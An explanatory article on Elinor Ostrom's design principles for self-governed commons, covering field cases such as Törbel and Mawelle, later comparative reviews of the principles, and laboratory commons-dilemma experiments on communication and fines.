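# Ostrom's design principles for self-governed commons, and whether they can scale to global firms and states

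## What is a commons dilemma, and what did Ostrom find in the field?

A commons is a resource that many people share, such as a pasture, a forest, a fishing ground or an irrigation canal. Economists long expected such resources to decline unless a government took charge of them or private owners divided them up. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) gathered evidence that many communities had kept their commons in good order without either, some of them for centuries. This work won her the Nobel memorial prize in economics. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), her prize lecture, challenged the presumption that governments always protect resources better than the users do. She is best known for her design principles, a list of eight features that long-lasting self-governed commons share. She drew the list mostly from villages and valleys. Whether anything similar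 can work among global companies and sovereign states is a harder question, which now arises for ocean fisheries and the race to build advanced AI.

### Hard to fence, easy to use up

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) defined a common-pool resource, the technical term for a commons, by two properties: keeping people out is costly, though not impossible, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. A fishing ground has both properties, because it is hard to fence and a fish caught by one boat can't be caught by another. Other kinds of goods lack at least one of them.

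| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to keep people out | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a subscription television channel |
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resource: a fishing ground | Public good: a weather forecast |

The fishing ground is a stock, and the fish that boats land each year are a flow. A renewable resource lasts as long as people on average take no more than nature replaces. Users therefore have to share out the flow, which they compete for, and look after the stock, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped. These two jobs are connected, because farmers who get less than their fair share of water from an irrigation canal have little reason to help mend it.

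A commons dilemma is a situation in which each user gains by taking more, although all would be better off if all took less.

### Hardin's pasture

The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the most famous account of this dilemma, although the idea is older. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* traces it to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist who asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were so stunted. Hardin (1968), in *Tragedy of the Commons*, pictured a pasture "open to all" and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman keeps the whole gain from the animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 but destroys grass worth 200, a loss of 20 for each herder. The owner is 80 better off, so he adds the cow. If the other nine reason the same way and each add a cow,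 every herder gains 100 but loses 200.

Hardin thought private property, or something like it, could save pastures and farmland. For air and water, which nobody can fence, he wanted coercive laws or taxes, but he said the coercion should be "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected. That could include a village making its own rules. Few of his followers took up this possibility, and a decade later, as Ostrom points out, Hardin himself named private enterprise and socialism as the only alternatives. William Ophuls presented a government with major coercive powers as the only remedy, while Robert J. Smith said the same of private property rights.

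### What the remedies take for granted

Ostrom used a small game to show how much the outcome depends on the details. Two herders share a meadow. If both keep to their half of what the grass can bear, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder earns more by overgrazing whatever the other does (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so both overgraze and earn nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

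A government could fine overgrazers 2. If its inspectors never err, overgrazing beside a careful neighbour brings 9 instead of 11, so restraint is the better choice. But if the inspectors are right only 70 per cent of the time, they miss three overgrazers in ten and wrongly fine three careful herders in ten. Beside a careful neighbour, restraint then brings 9.4 on average and overgrazing 9.6. Both herders overgraze again, and each ends with an average of −1.4 after fines, which is worse than with no government. With these payoffs, the inspectors must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for the fines to prevent overgrazing.

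Dividing the meadow requires fences, which cost money, and stops the herders from sharing the risk of uneven rain. Rain may fall on one half this year and on the other half next year, leaving each herder in turn short of grass.

Ostrom disputed the claim that only states or markets can solve the dilemma, though she did not conclude that they always fail. She offered another possibility, in which the herders negotiate a rule themselves and pay someone to enforce only what they have agreed. They see the meadow and one another every day, so they often know more than a distant inspector. But they can also misjudge how much grazing the meadow can support or let their monitoring lapse, and Ostrom called this arrangement no panacea.

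Her other objection was that Hardin had described open access, where anyone may use a resource and nobody governs it. A commons with members and rules is different, even though it also has neither a single owner nor a ministry in charge. Officials who confuse the two can do damage. Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India all nationalised forests that villages had managed. The new agencies could not hire enough foresters to enforce their regulations, and paid those they had so little that bribes became common. Forests that villages had once protected with limits became open access. In Nepal, villagers who believed they had lost their forests began to strip them. The government reversed its policy in 1978 and started handing forest land back to villages, with encouraging results for replanting.

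### The second-order dilemma

Theorists had a serious reason to doubt that herders could write and enforce their own rules. Somebody has to call the meeting, draft the rule, watch the pasture and confront the neighbour who cheats. Whoever does this work bears the burden, but everyone benefits, so each person would rather leave it to others. Efforts to solve the commons dilemma therefore face the same kind of problem, known as the second-order dilemma.

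Ostrom took the argument from two scholars. The political scientist Robert Bates reasoned that a new set of rules is itself a collective good, which rational people will try to enjoy without contributing. Jon Elster, a social theorist, asked why a selfish worker should ostracise a colleague who refuses to join the union, since the worker who punishes bears the cost while the benefit is spread thinly over all the members. Paying people to punish leaves the problem of who will fund the payments.

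The difficulties also make one another worse. Nobody can believe a promise to obey a rule if nobody is watching, and without believable promises there is little point in proposing rules. Economists could explain how organisations with someone in charge solve these problems. An entrepreneur who keeps the profit has a reason to watch the workers, and a ruler who keeps the surplus from taxes has a reason to punish rebels. Economists had no accepted account of how a group of equals could do the same. The herders' restraint on a well-kept pasture was therefore less puzzling than the existence of the rule and of people who enforced it.

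### Choosing the cases

*Governing the Commons* relies mostly on other researchers' fieldwork. Anthropologists, historians, engineers and ecologists had published detailed studies of villages and canals, often in obscure publications, and seldom cited anyone outside their discipline. Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University compiled a bibliography that eventually approached 5,000 cases. Her team kept the studies that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results.

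The book itself uses far fewer cases. Ostrom limited it to scarce, renewable resources that lay within one country and supported between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on them. She left out cases in which the users could do major harm to outsiders. She compared her choice to a biologist's choice to study a simple organism because a process shows up clearly in it, and she said that the cases were not a random sample.

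Her final comparison has fourteen entries, some of which cover several places. She judged six robust, three fragile and five failed. The robust arrangements include mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, and the oldest goes back more than 1,000 years. She called an arrangement robust if its users had changed the rules by procedures they had already agreed on.

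### Törbel: cows and winter hay

In the 1970s, the anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the upper Valais, in the Swiss Alps. Its families own their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows privately, but hold the high summer pastures, forests, waste land, irrigation works and paths in common. Written records of these arrangements begin in 1224, and in 1483 the residents signed articles that set up an association to regulate the commons more closely. Buying land in the village did not give an outsider any right to the common pasture. The existing members decided whom to admit.

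The central rule, which dates from 1517, forbids citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Winter feed comes from a household's own hay, so the amount of private land it has limits its use of common land, and nobody can buy a large herd in spring and graze it on the mountain. The rule is also easy to check. All the cows go up together, and someone has to count them at the start anyway, because each family's share of the season's cheese depends on the number it sent. A local official could fine anyone who exceeded the quota and keep half of the fine, which gave at least one person in the village a financial reason to do the unpopular work of enforcement.

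Every citizen votes on the village statutes. The cattle owners meet each year to elect officials and hire the herding staff. They owe labour on roads, corrals and manuring in proportion to the cattle they send. In the forest, the village forester marks the trees that are ready to cut. Teams of households fell them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks, and the households then draw lots for the stacks.

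According to Ostrom, the land has stayed productive for centuries under this system. Late marriage and emigration helped by keeping the population down. The villagers had known private ownership for at least five centuries but chose to keep common ownership for land with low, unreliable yields per hectare. Törbel is not typical in every detail, but communities or cooperatives own about four-fifths of Switzerland's alpine territory in common, and reports of overuse are rare. Some of the exceptions are pastures that several villages share without common rules.

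### Mawelle: a good rule without a gate

Mawelle, a fishing village on the south coast of Sri Lanka, had clever rules but still failed. Its fishers caught anchovies with beach seines, nets half a mile long that need at least eight men to pull. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, and some spots and hours were much better than others, so the villagers rotated the nets to give each one a turn at the best launching place at dawn. The anthropologist Paul Alexander, who spent two years there, never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although three men were murdered in the village during his stay.

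The sequence shared out the fish but did not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, and a family could get more of the catch by adding a net. With twenty nets, one share brought 1/160 of the annual catch. Two sons who inherited it would get 1/320 each, but if one of them joined in a new net, each would get 1/168. Then a new road and an ice factory opened the market for fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. The village had 32 registered nets in 1933 and 71 nets by 1945, though the beach could make good use of only 20 to 30.

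The fishers understood what was happening and repeatedly petitioned officials to enforce a 1933 law that capped the number of nets. In 1946 they won a cap of 77, which slowed the growth for almost two decades. In the 1960s two faction leaders with friends in politics got permission for 24 more. The other fishers tried to shut the newcomers out by restarting the sequence before the new nets' turn came. This ended in a brawl at sea in 1966, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turn. By 1971 each net was used an average of seven times a year.

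Ostrom attributed the failure to a lack of authority. The villagers could not make or enforce a rule on entry, and the officials who could do so gave in to political favourites. Population growth and rising prices created the pressure, but a community that controlled its own membership might have withstood it, as Törbel's did.

### The eight principles

The operating rules differ so much among the lasting cases that no single rule can explain why those cases survived. Ostrom instead looked for features underlying the rules and listed eight.

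1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. People who hold back can then trust that outsiders will not take what they saved.
2. Rules that fit the place: limits on use suit local conditions and match what users must contribute in labour, materials or money. Such rules waste less, and people accept burdens more readily when they match benefits.
3. A say in the rules: most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. They see first when a rule works badly.
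4. Monitoring: the people who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. A guard who slacks soon loses the job.
5. Graduated sanctions: a first or minor breach brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious breaches bring larger ones. A small fine reminds someone who slipped in a bad year without making an enemy.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby. Even a rule as plain as "send one person for a day's work" starts arguments about whether a child counts.
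7. A recognised right to organise: outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make rules. Otherwise anyone who dislikes a rule can go over the villagers' heads, as happened in Mawelle.
8. Nested enterprises, for larger systems: local groups sit inside bigger ones that handle what they cannot. Farmers on one ditch can arrange turns, but they cannot run the dam that feeds every ditch.

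The robust cases met every principle that applied to them. That proves little for the oldest cases, since Ostrom had drawn the principles from them. The failures are better evidence. None met more than three of the eight principles, and the fragile cases fell in between. The entry for three groundwater basins in California comes close to a before-and-after test, because it counts as a failure under the basins' early rules and as robust under their later ones. Still, there were only five failures, and Ostrom scored the cases against her own list.

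### What she claimed

Ostrom called the list "still quite speculative" and would not say that its items were necessary for success, though she expected further research to identify a necessary set. She called the lasting institutions successful because both the rules and the resource had survived, and did not claim that they were the best possible. The principles describe what such institutions have in common but do not prescribe rules for a particular village. The wintering rule, for example, would be useless to a fishery. Her cases showed that durable self-government was feasible, but she said they did not show that it was likely.

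Ostrom also thought Hardin's model applied where users do not communicate, act alone and find it hard to change the rules. In those conditions she expected ruin much as he did, and she gave the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries as examples. The groups she studied had at most about 15,000 users, and each was under a single national government.

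## Do the eight principles hold up when many cases are compared?

Cases other than Ostrom's own provide a fairer test of her list. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) gathered two decades of later research and found the principles well supported, though some much better than others. Separate comparisons of forests and canals also link local control to better results, but it is harder to establish whether the principles cause those results.

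### Ninety-one studies and seventy-seven cases

The team searched academic databases, journals and the commons library at Indiana University, then checked the works each study cited and the works that cited it. They kept only work published after Ostrom's book that bore on the principles, even if it didn't mention them. They ended up with 46 detailed case studies, 28 syntheses, 8 statistical studies and 9 theoretical works, 91 in all. Two coders rated how far each study supported the principles, from 1 to 5, and the team used the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". The sharpest criticism came from the theoretical works, which averaged only 2.33 and some of which object that the principles neglect power and history. The review was not fully independent of Ostrom, since all three authors worked at her university and she commented on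 the manuscript.

A score for a whole study cannot show which principles matter, so Cox and colleagues picked out 77 cases, most of them a community or group of communities managing one resource. They recorded whether each case was a long-term success or a clear failure and whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where the study's information was missing or unclear. They also split three of the principles in two, so they tested eleven features. Their counts work out as follows.

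| Feature tested | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1B. Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2A. Limits on use suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2B. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users have a say in the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4A. Monitors are at work | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
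| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Cheap, quick conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Recognised right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common in successes than in failures. The widest gaps were for benefits that match contributions and for monitors who answer to the users. Simply having monitors made less difference, as two forests in Nepal illustrate. In Jylachitti, households paid two guards and supervised them. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no part in supervising them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

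Nested enterprises, a recognised right to organise and clear resource boundaries had the weakest links with success. For nesting, chance alone would produce a link at least as strong six or seven times in a hundred. Nesting and recognition connect a local group to larger bodies, so the evidence is weakest for the principles most relevant to scaling up. Cox and colleagues thought it plausible that several principles, including nesting and proportional benefits, would apply at higher levels of government, but they had not analysed any large systems and remained uncertain.

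### Why eight became eleven

After the analysis, the team proposed new wording for the three principles they had divided and left the other five alone.

| Ostrom's principle | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | 1A. A clear line separates legitimate users from everyone else | 1B. Clear boundaries mark off the resource from its wider environment |
| 2. Rules that fit the place | 2A. Rules on use and upkeep fit local social and environmental conditions | 2B. What users get is in proportion to the labour, materials or money they must put in |
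| 4. Monitoring | 4A. Monitors who answer to the users watch what users take and contribute | 4B. Monitors who answer to the users watch the condition of the resource |

They split the first principle because membership boundaries and territorial boundaries each often affected results independently, with membership having the stronger effect. The two need not coincide. Herding groups in the Sahel, for example, manage some overlapping zones jointly and negotiate access to others as needed. According to Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues in *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons* (2016), the policy scholar Eduardo Araral objected to the split. He argued that Ostrom had deliberately kept the two together because she used "boundaries" to mean enforceable property rights, not lines on a map.

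The second principle also contained two conditions, since a rule can suit a forest and still divide the work unfairly. In the Peruvian irrigation system of Huaynacotas, farmers contribute to maintenance in proportion to the land they irrigate, which they regard as fair. Condition 2A includes the word "social" because rules can conflict with custom as well as with ecology. Dhulikhel's municipality banned all harvesting in its forest, although villagers had always gathered leaf litter and fallen twigs there, and few people complied.

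The test divided the monitoring principle into whether monitors were present and whether they were accountable. The final wording instead divides it into monitoring people and monitoring the resource, and requires accountability in both. A village could detect every cheat and still ruin its fishery if it set the catch limit too high. In a comparison of four American oyster fisheries, the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. The counts in the first table do not test this new division.

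### Which principles go together

Cox and colleagues tested each feature by itself, but communities adopt them in combination. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries). They counted a case as successful only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users were free of conflict and distrust. The 39 successes averaged 8.7 of the eleven features, and the 30 failures averaged 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six features, 30 per cent of the irrigation systems, 20 per cent of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded.

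The team used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which combinations of features mattered. This method lists the features of every case and looks for the smallest combinations that always accompany success. It needs complete information, which was available for only 27 cases. Eleven features can combine in 2,048 ways, so 27 cases can cover little more than one per cent of the possibilities. The analysis produced four combinations, each containing nearly all eleven features. Most included clear resource boundaries, benefits that match contributions, accountable monitors and conflict resolution, plus five or six other features.

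Clear resource boundaries did poorly in the 2010 counts but appear in these recipes. The results are compatible because 60 of the 69 cases had clear resource boundaries, including almost every success and many failures.

The team then added the incomplete cases, coding every blank first as "absent" and then as "present". The exact combinations of principles linked to success changed with the coding, so they don't reliably show which principles a community could leave out. A steadier pattern was that rules that suit local conditions and benefits that match contributions often occurred together in successes and very rarely in failures, for all three kinds of resource. Baggio and colleagues also suggested, only as a starting point, that clear membership matters most where the resource moves, as tuna do, and that monitoring matters most where it stays put.

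### Fisheries, forests and canals

Because both of these reviews rest on the same cases, they are not independent confirmations. Other researchers started from different data.

Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011), in *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, examined 130 fisheries that communities managed jointly with governments, and counted how many of eight desirable outcomes each one achieved. According to the University of Washington, where Hilborn worked, 40 per cent achieved at least six and another 25 per cent achieved four or five. Because all the fisheries were jointly managed, we cannot tell from these percentages whether another system would have done better. Strong community leaders were the most important attribute of the successful fisheries, followed by catch quotas, social cohesion and protected areas. Ostrom's second principle covers rules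 such as quotas, but leadership is not on her list. Crona, Gelcich and Bodin, in *The importance of interplay between leadership and social capital*, later found that leadership works in combination with particular kinds of social tie, and advised researchers to stop grouping those ties together as "social capital".

In *Forest commons and local enforcement*, Chhatre and Agrawal (2008) studied enforcement using data on 152 shared forests in nine countries. According to local users, guards and forestry specialists, 47 per cent of the forests had degraded over five years, 37 per cent had regenerated and 15 per cent had stayed the same. The researchers rated local enforcement from 0 to 5 and estimated its link with regrowth, holding constant other factors such as forest size and the number of users. Where households relied heavily on the forest for firewood, the chance of regrowth was above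 60 per cent with strong enforcement and below 20 per cent with none.

Enforcement also worked better when the community did other work on the forest together. At a medium level of enforcement, a forest had a better than even chance of regrowth if the community also planted saplings and cleared debris, but only a 25 per cent chance if it did not. Larger forests did worse, probably because they are harder to watch. The number of users had almost no link with degradation. *Forest commons and local enforcement* strongly supports two or three of the principles but does not test all eight. A smaller study of 55 forests in Nepal, *Drivers of reforestation in human-dominated forests*, also linked regrowth to local monitoring and to who held the rights to the forest.

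Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* compares 183 irrigation systems run by farmers in Nepal with 48 run by a state agency. Farmers at the tail end of a canal get water last, so their supply is a good measure of how well a system works. The tail end got adequate and predictable water in 53 per cent of the farmer-run systems and 11 per cent of the agency-run ones. The project's funder worried that farmers did better only because their systems were smaller, so the team added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones. The farmer-run systems still did better after the team allowed for size and slope.

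The agency's systems did worse even though most had better equipment, including permanent steel and concrete headworks, the structures that divert water from a river. Ostrom thought the headworks were part of the reason. Farmers must repeatedly rebuild traditional headworks of mud and wood, and those at the top of the canal need the labour of farmers at the tail end, who can insist on a share of the water in return. Permanent headworks end this dependence, so the farmers at the top can soak their own fields first. Systems with fully lined canals did well because more of the water reached the tail end, so Ostrom did not conclude that concrete was harmful. She also acknowledged that some farmer-run systems had failed completely.

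### What comparisons of this kind can show

Researchers can study a lasting commons for generations, but one that collapsed long ago may have left no records and nobody to interview. Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*, pointed out that earlier reviews had also left gaps in the study of young commons and of how a commons' survival relates to its success. An invented example shows how studying mostly survivors can make a useless feature look helpful. Suppose 200 villages each have a commons, and half of these last. In each half, four-fifths of the villages have a feature that makes no difference, such as a blue meeting hall. Researchers study every commons that lasted but only one in ten of those that failed.

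| | Blue hall | No blue hall |
|---|---|---|
| All commons that lasted | 80 | 20 |
| All commons that failed | 80 | 20 |
| Lasting commons that researchers studied | 80 | 20 |
| Failed commons that researchers studied | 8 | 2 |

A village counts in favour of blue halls if it lasted and had one, or if it failed and lacked one. The full set of villages gives 100 cases in favour and 100 against. The studied villages give 82 in favour and 28 against, a ratio of nearly three to one, which is higher than the two to one that Cox and colleagues reported for nested enterprises. Comparing rates avoids the mistake, because 80 per cent of the studied successes and 80 per cent of the studied failures have a blue hall. Cox and colleagues also ran a statistical test that compares rates, and ten of their eleven features passed it at the usual 5 per cent level. The surplus of survivors therefore cannot explain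 their results by itself.

Missing information can distort the rates too. If the studies of failed villages left out half of the blue halls, and a coder recorded unmentioned halls as absent, only four of the ten failures would seem to have one. Blue halls would then appear in 80 per cent of successes and 40 per cent of failures. Cox and colleagues avoided this by leaving missing information blank, but that left few cases for some features. Their impressive result for benefits that match contributions rests on 22 of the 77 cases. The blanks may not be random, because an author explaining a success has good reason to describe the rules that worked.

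Coding also depends on judgement. An earlier version of the review, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), drew on 112 studies and counted 44 results in favour of conflict resolution and 2 against. A year later, with a different set of studies and new coding rules, the review counted 32 in favour and 10 against. When Ratajczyk and colleagues checked how often the coders of the 69 cases agreed, agreement was highest for boundaries and lowest for nesting. The results for nested enterprises may therefore be weak partly because nesting is hard to recognise in written case studies.

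Because the features tend to occur together, a useless one could also look effective when it accompanies a useful one. To separate their effects, researchers would need many communities that have one but not the other, and such communities are scarce. A factor outside the list may also produce both the rules and the success. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor proposed that the people in Ostrom's successful communities were vulnerable to one another, which would help them both make rules and keep them. Resistance from the people involved may matter too, since *Actor Resistance Influences Effectiveness of Ostrom's Design Principles for Governing Contested Landscapes* (2024) links it to the principles' effectiveness.

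The condition of a forest can also affect how villagers manage it. In an earlier study of 95 community forests in India, Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. They concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition, so a simple comparison would make guards look harmful. A comparison could equally make guards look more effective than they are, because a thriving forest gives villagers both the money to pay a guard and a reason to protect it. The 2008 forest study has the same problem, since regrowth over the previous five years could have encouraged strict enforcement as well as resulted from it. Randomised trials of community monitoring can rule out both errors, because chance decides which villages start to monitor.

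## What happens when people play the commons dilemma in a laboratory?

In a laboratory, researchers can separate the effects of things that tend to occur together in real villages, such as talk and penalties, by introducing them one at a time while keeping the invented resource the same. Ostrom and two economists at Indiana University, James Walker and Roy Gardner, began running these experiments in the late 1980s. Players who could not communicate overused the resource at least as badly as theory predicted. Players who could talk overused it much less, even though nobody could enforce their promises to one another. Fines without communication achieved little.

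### Eight players and two markets

The best-known experiment comes from *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992). Eight players each receive 10 tokens a round, or 25 in a second version, and privately divide them between two markets. A token in the safe market always earns 5 units. The other market, the commons, returns 23X − 0.25X² units if the players put in X tokens altogether, and they share this in proportion to the tokens each put in. Each token there earns 23 − 0.25X units, so every extra token lowers the return on each of the others by a quarter of a unit.

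A token in the commons gives up the 5 units it would have earned safely. The group's gain from using the commons is therefore

23X − 0.25X² − 5X = 18X − 0.25X².

One more token adds about 18 − 0.5X to this gain. That amount falls to zero when X is 36, so the group's gain peaks at 324 units, with an average of 4.5 tokens from each player.

A self-interested player considers only their own earnings. If that player has already put in x tokens, one more adds about 18 − 0.25X − 0.25x to those earnings. The last term is the fall in what the player's own tokens earn, and the expression leaves out the loss to everyone else. If all eight players reason this way, X equals 8x, and the expression reaches zero when 18 = 2.25x. Each player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The group gains 128 units there,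 just under 40 per cent of the possible 324.

The group earns the most when its members put a total of 36 tokens in the commons, but players are still tempted to add more. At that total, a player with 4 tokens in the commons who adds a fifth gains 7.75 units, after subtracting the 5 units that token would have earned in the safe market. The other seven players together lose 8 units, so the group loses a quarter of a unit overall.

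Playing the game 20 or 30 times does not change the prediction. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so self-interested players each put in 8. Since they will do so whatever happened before, they have no reason to hold back in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### What talk and fines did

The table gives the results reported in Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) and her Nobel lecture. Each percentage is the share of the possible gain that the groups achieved. A negative figure means the groups would have earned more by leaving the commons alone.

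| What the players could do | Tokens each | Share of possible gain | Share after the cost of fining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% | – |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | nearly 100% | – |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | – |
| Fine one another, without talking | 25 | 39% | improvement wiped out |
| Talk once, then use fines the experimenters had set | 25 | 85% | 69% |
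| Talk once and choose their own fines | 25 | 93% | 90% |
| Talk once and decide against fines | 25 | 56% | – |

When players could not talk, the average for the 10-token groups was close to the prediction, but individual players rarely put in the predicted 8 tokens. They raised their use until returns fell sharply, cut back, and raised it again when returns recovered. Deadman later programmed simple artificial agents with similar rules of thumb, and the simulation produced the same cycles. Game theory makes the same prediction for the 10-token and 25-token groups, so it does not explain why the 25-token groups did so much worse. They could do more damage, however. By putting every token into the commons, eight players with 10 tokens each can lose at most 160 units, while eight players with 25 tokens each can lose 6,400.

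In the talking treatments, players first completed ten rounds in silence. Before each later round, they met face to face to discuss what to do, then returned to their terminals to choose in private. Afterwards they learned only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had broken the agreement but not who. They scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting. One player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Players exceeded the agreed amount in only 5 per cent of choices (19 of 368) in the 10-token version and 13 per cent in the 25-token version.

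Arithmetic may explain part of this difference. Suppose that six players keep to 4 tokens each and the other two take whatever pays them best. In the 10-token version, the two cheats put in all their tokens, for a total of 44. Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource* that the group still gets 95 per cent of the possible gain. Each of the six honest players gains 28 units, compared with 16 at the self-interested equilibrium, where there is no agreement. With 25 tokens to spend, the cheats would put in 16 each, and each honest player would gain only 16 units, the same as with no agreement. A low enough limit on what each player can take therefore leaves the honest players better off with an imperfect agreement than with none.

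Enforcement poses the second-order dilemma again, so theory predicts that nobody will pay to fine a cheat. In the experiment, players could see what each of the others had put in and could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from one of them. Players imposed fines far more often than predicted, and more often when the fee was lower. Most fines went to the heaviest users, but some players who had been fined took revenge on the lightest users, whom they suspected of having fined them. The fees and fines together cost players as much as they gained from restraint.

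Groups that designed their own system did best. The researchers invited back people who had already played with and without fines, and let them decide on a joint plan and a schedule of penalties. Four of the six groups adopted fines, ranging from 10 cents to a dollar, and broke their agreements 4 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the two groups that declined fines. This comparison probably overstates the effect of fines, because the groups chose whether to adopt them, and a group that can agree on penalties may already be better at cooperating. These players were also more experienced than those in the other treatments. All the treatments had few groups. The two averages for silent groups come from three groups each, and those for groups that talked repeatedly come from four and six.

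### Why a promise should not matter, and why it does

Game theorists call such conversation "cheap talk", because players face no penalty for breaking a promise. Cheap talk is useful when people only need to coordinate. Two drivers who agree to keep left have no reason to break the agreement. But in a commons dilemma, each player gains by persuading the others to hold back and then taking more. The others know this, so they should ignore any promise, and the outcome should be the same as if nobody had spoken.

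One explanation for the contrary result is that talk helps players work out which total would earn the most. This cannot be the full explanation, because players who know the best total are still tempted to exceed it. Talk may also change what players expect of one another. Someone who is willing to hold back only if others do may trust them to do so after hearing them promise it face to face. Others suggest that conversation makes players feel they belong to a group, or exposes cheats to peer pressure. Ostrom favoured the explanation that many people have learned to value keeping promises. She pointed out that broken agreements made players angry, and that those who broke them tended to return to the agreed level after a scolding, even though nobody knew who they were.

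The experiments have not established how much each of these contributes, and the medium and setting may matter too. Buckley and colleagues compared Ostrom's games with one in which twelve players, with 28 tokens each, talked in an online chat room. When players could talk, the results were similar to those of Ostrom's 25-token groups and well short of the near-perfect results of her 10-token groups. The number of players, the tokens and the form of conversation all differed, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the shortfall.

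### A resource that grows back

In the token game, overuse in one round does not reduce what is available in the next. Real fish and trees need time to recover, and users must decide where and when to harvest as well as how much. Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, built a game with these features. Five players moved figures around a computer screen of 29 by 29 cells to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. The screen started with 210 tokens, and new ones grew at a rate that depended on how many remained. A group that stripped the screen at once would collect little more than the original 210 in a four-minute period. A group that kept the screen half full until near the end, and then harvested everything, could expect about 665.

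The team tested 165 people in 33 groups. Each group played three periods with neither talk nor fines and three with talk, fines or both, and the order varied. Players talked by text message before each period. To fine another player, which they could do at any moment, they paid one token to remove two of that player's tokens.

Groups that started without being able to talk or impose fines collected all the tokens on the screen in about 90 seconds, and they were faster in the second and third periods than in the first. According to the team's statistical model, such a group collected about 290 tokens in its first period and 270 in its third. Once its members could talk, the figure rose to about 405, and then to 440 by their third conversation. Many groups agreed to wait for a set time before harvesting so that the tokens could multiply. Groups that could talk only in the first half kept up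 most of their restraint in the second.

Fines alone brought no improvement, even before subtracting their cost. Without talk, fined players could not tell whether their offence was harvesting too fast, too much or in the wrong place, and they behaved no differently afterwards. Fined players did slow down when talk was allowed. Players who could not talk also said they were reluctant to fine others for fear of retaliation, and 13 per cent of fines did provoke a fine in return.

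Combining fines with talk did not significantly improve on talk alone, and the cooperation was less durable. When both ended, harvests fell in groups that had used fines but not in groups that had not. The team suspected that punishment had eroded the players' agreements. But groups may have used fines because they already contained more cheats, who would also have undermined cooperation later. The result is consistent with the success of self-chosen fines in the earlier game, because these players had no say in the penalties. In *Science paper*, a note on his website, Janssen wrote that the team was not sure precisely why talk had such a strong and lasting effect.

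### When punishment hits the wrong people

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied punishment in a related game, in which people contribute to a common fund instead of taking from a common resource. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units a round. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so the group gained 1.6 but the giver lost 0.6. In half of the rounds, players could then pay one unit to take three from another member. Nobody met the same person twice because the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, so a punisher could not profit from the target's better behaviour later.

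More than four in five players punished somebody at least once, mostly people who had given less than average. In the last round with punishment, over three-quarters of the players contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, while in the last round without it, about three-quarters contributed 5 or less. People were evidently willing to do the work of enforcement unpaid, though theorists had expected them to leave it to others.

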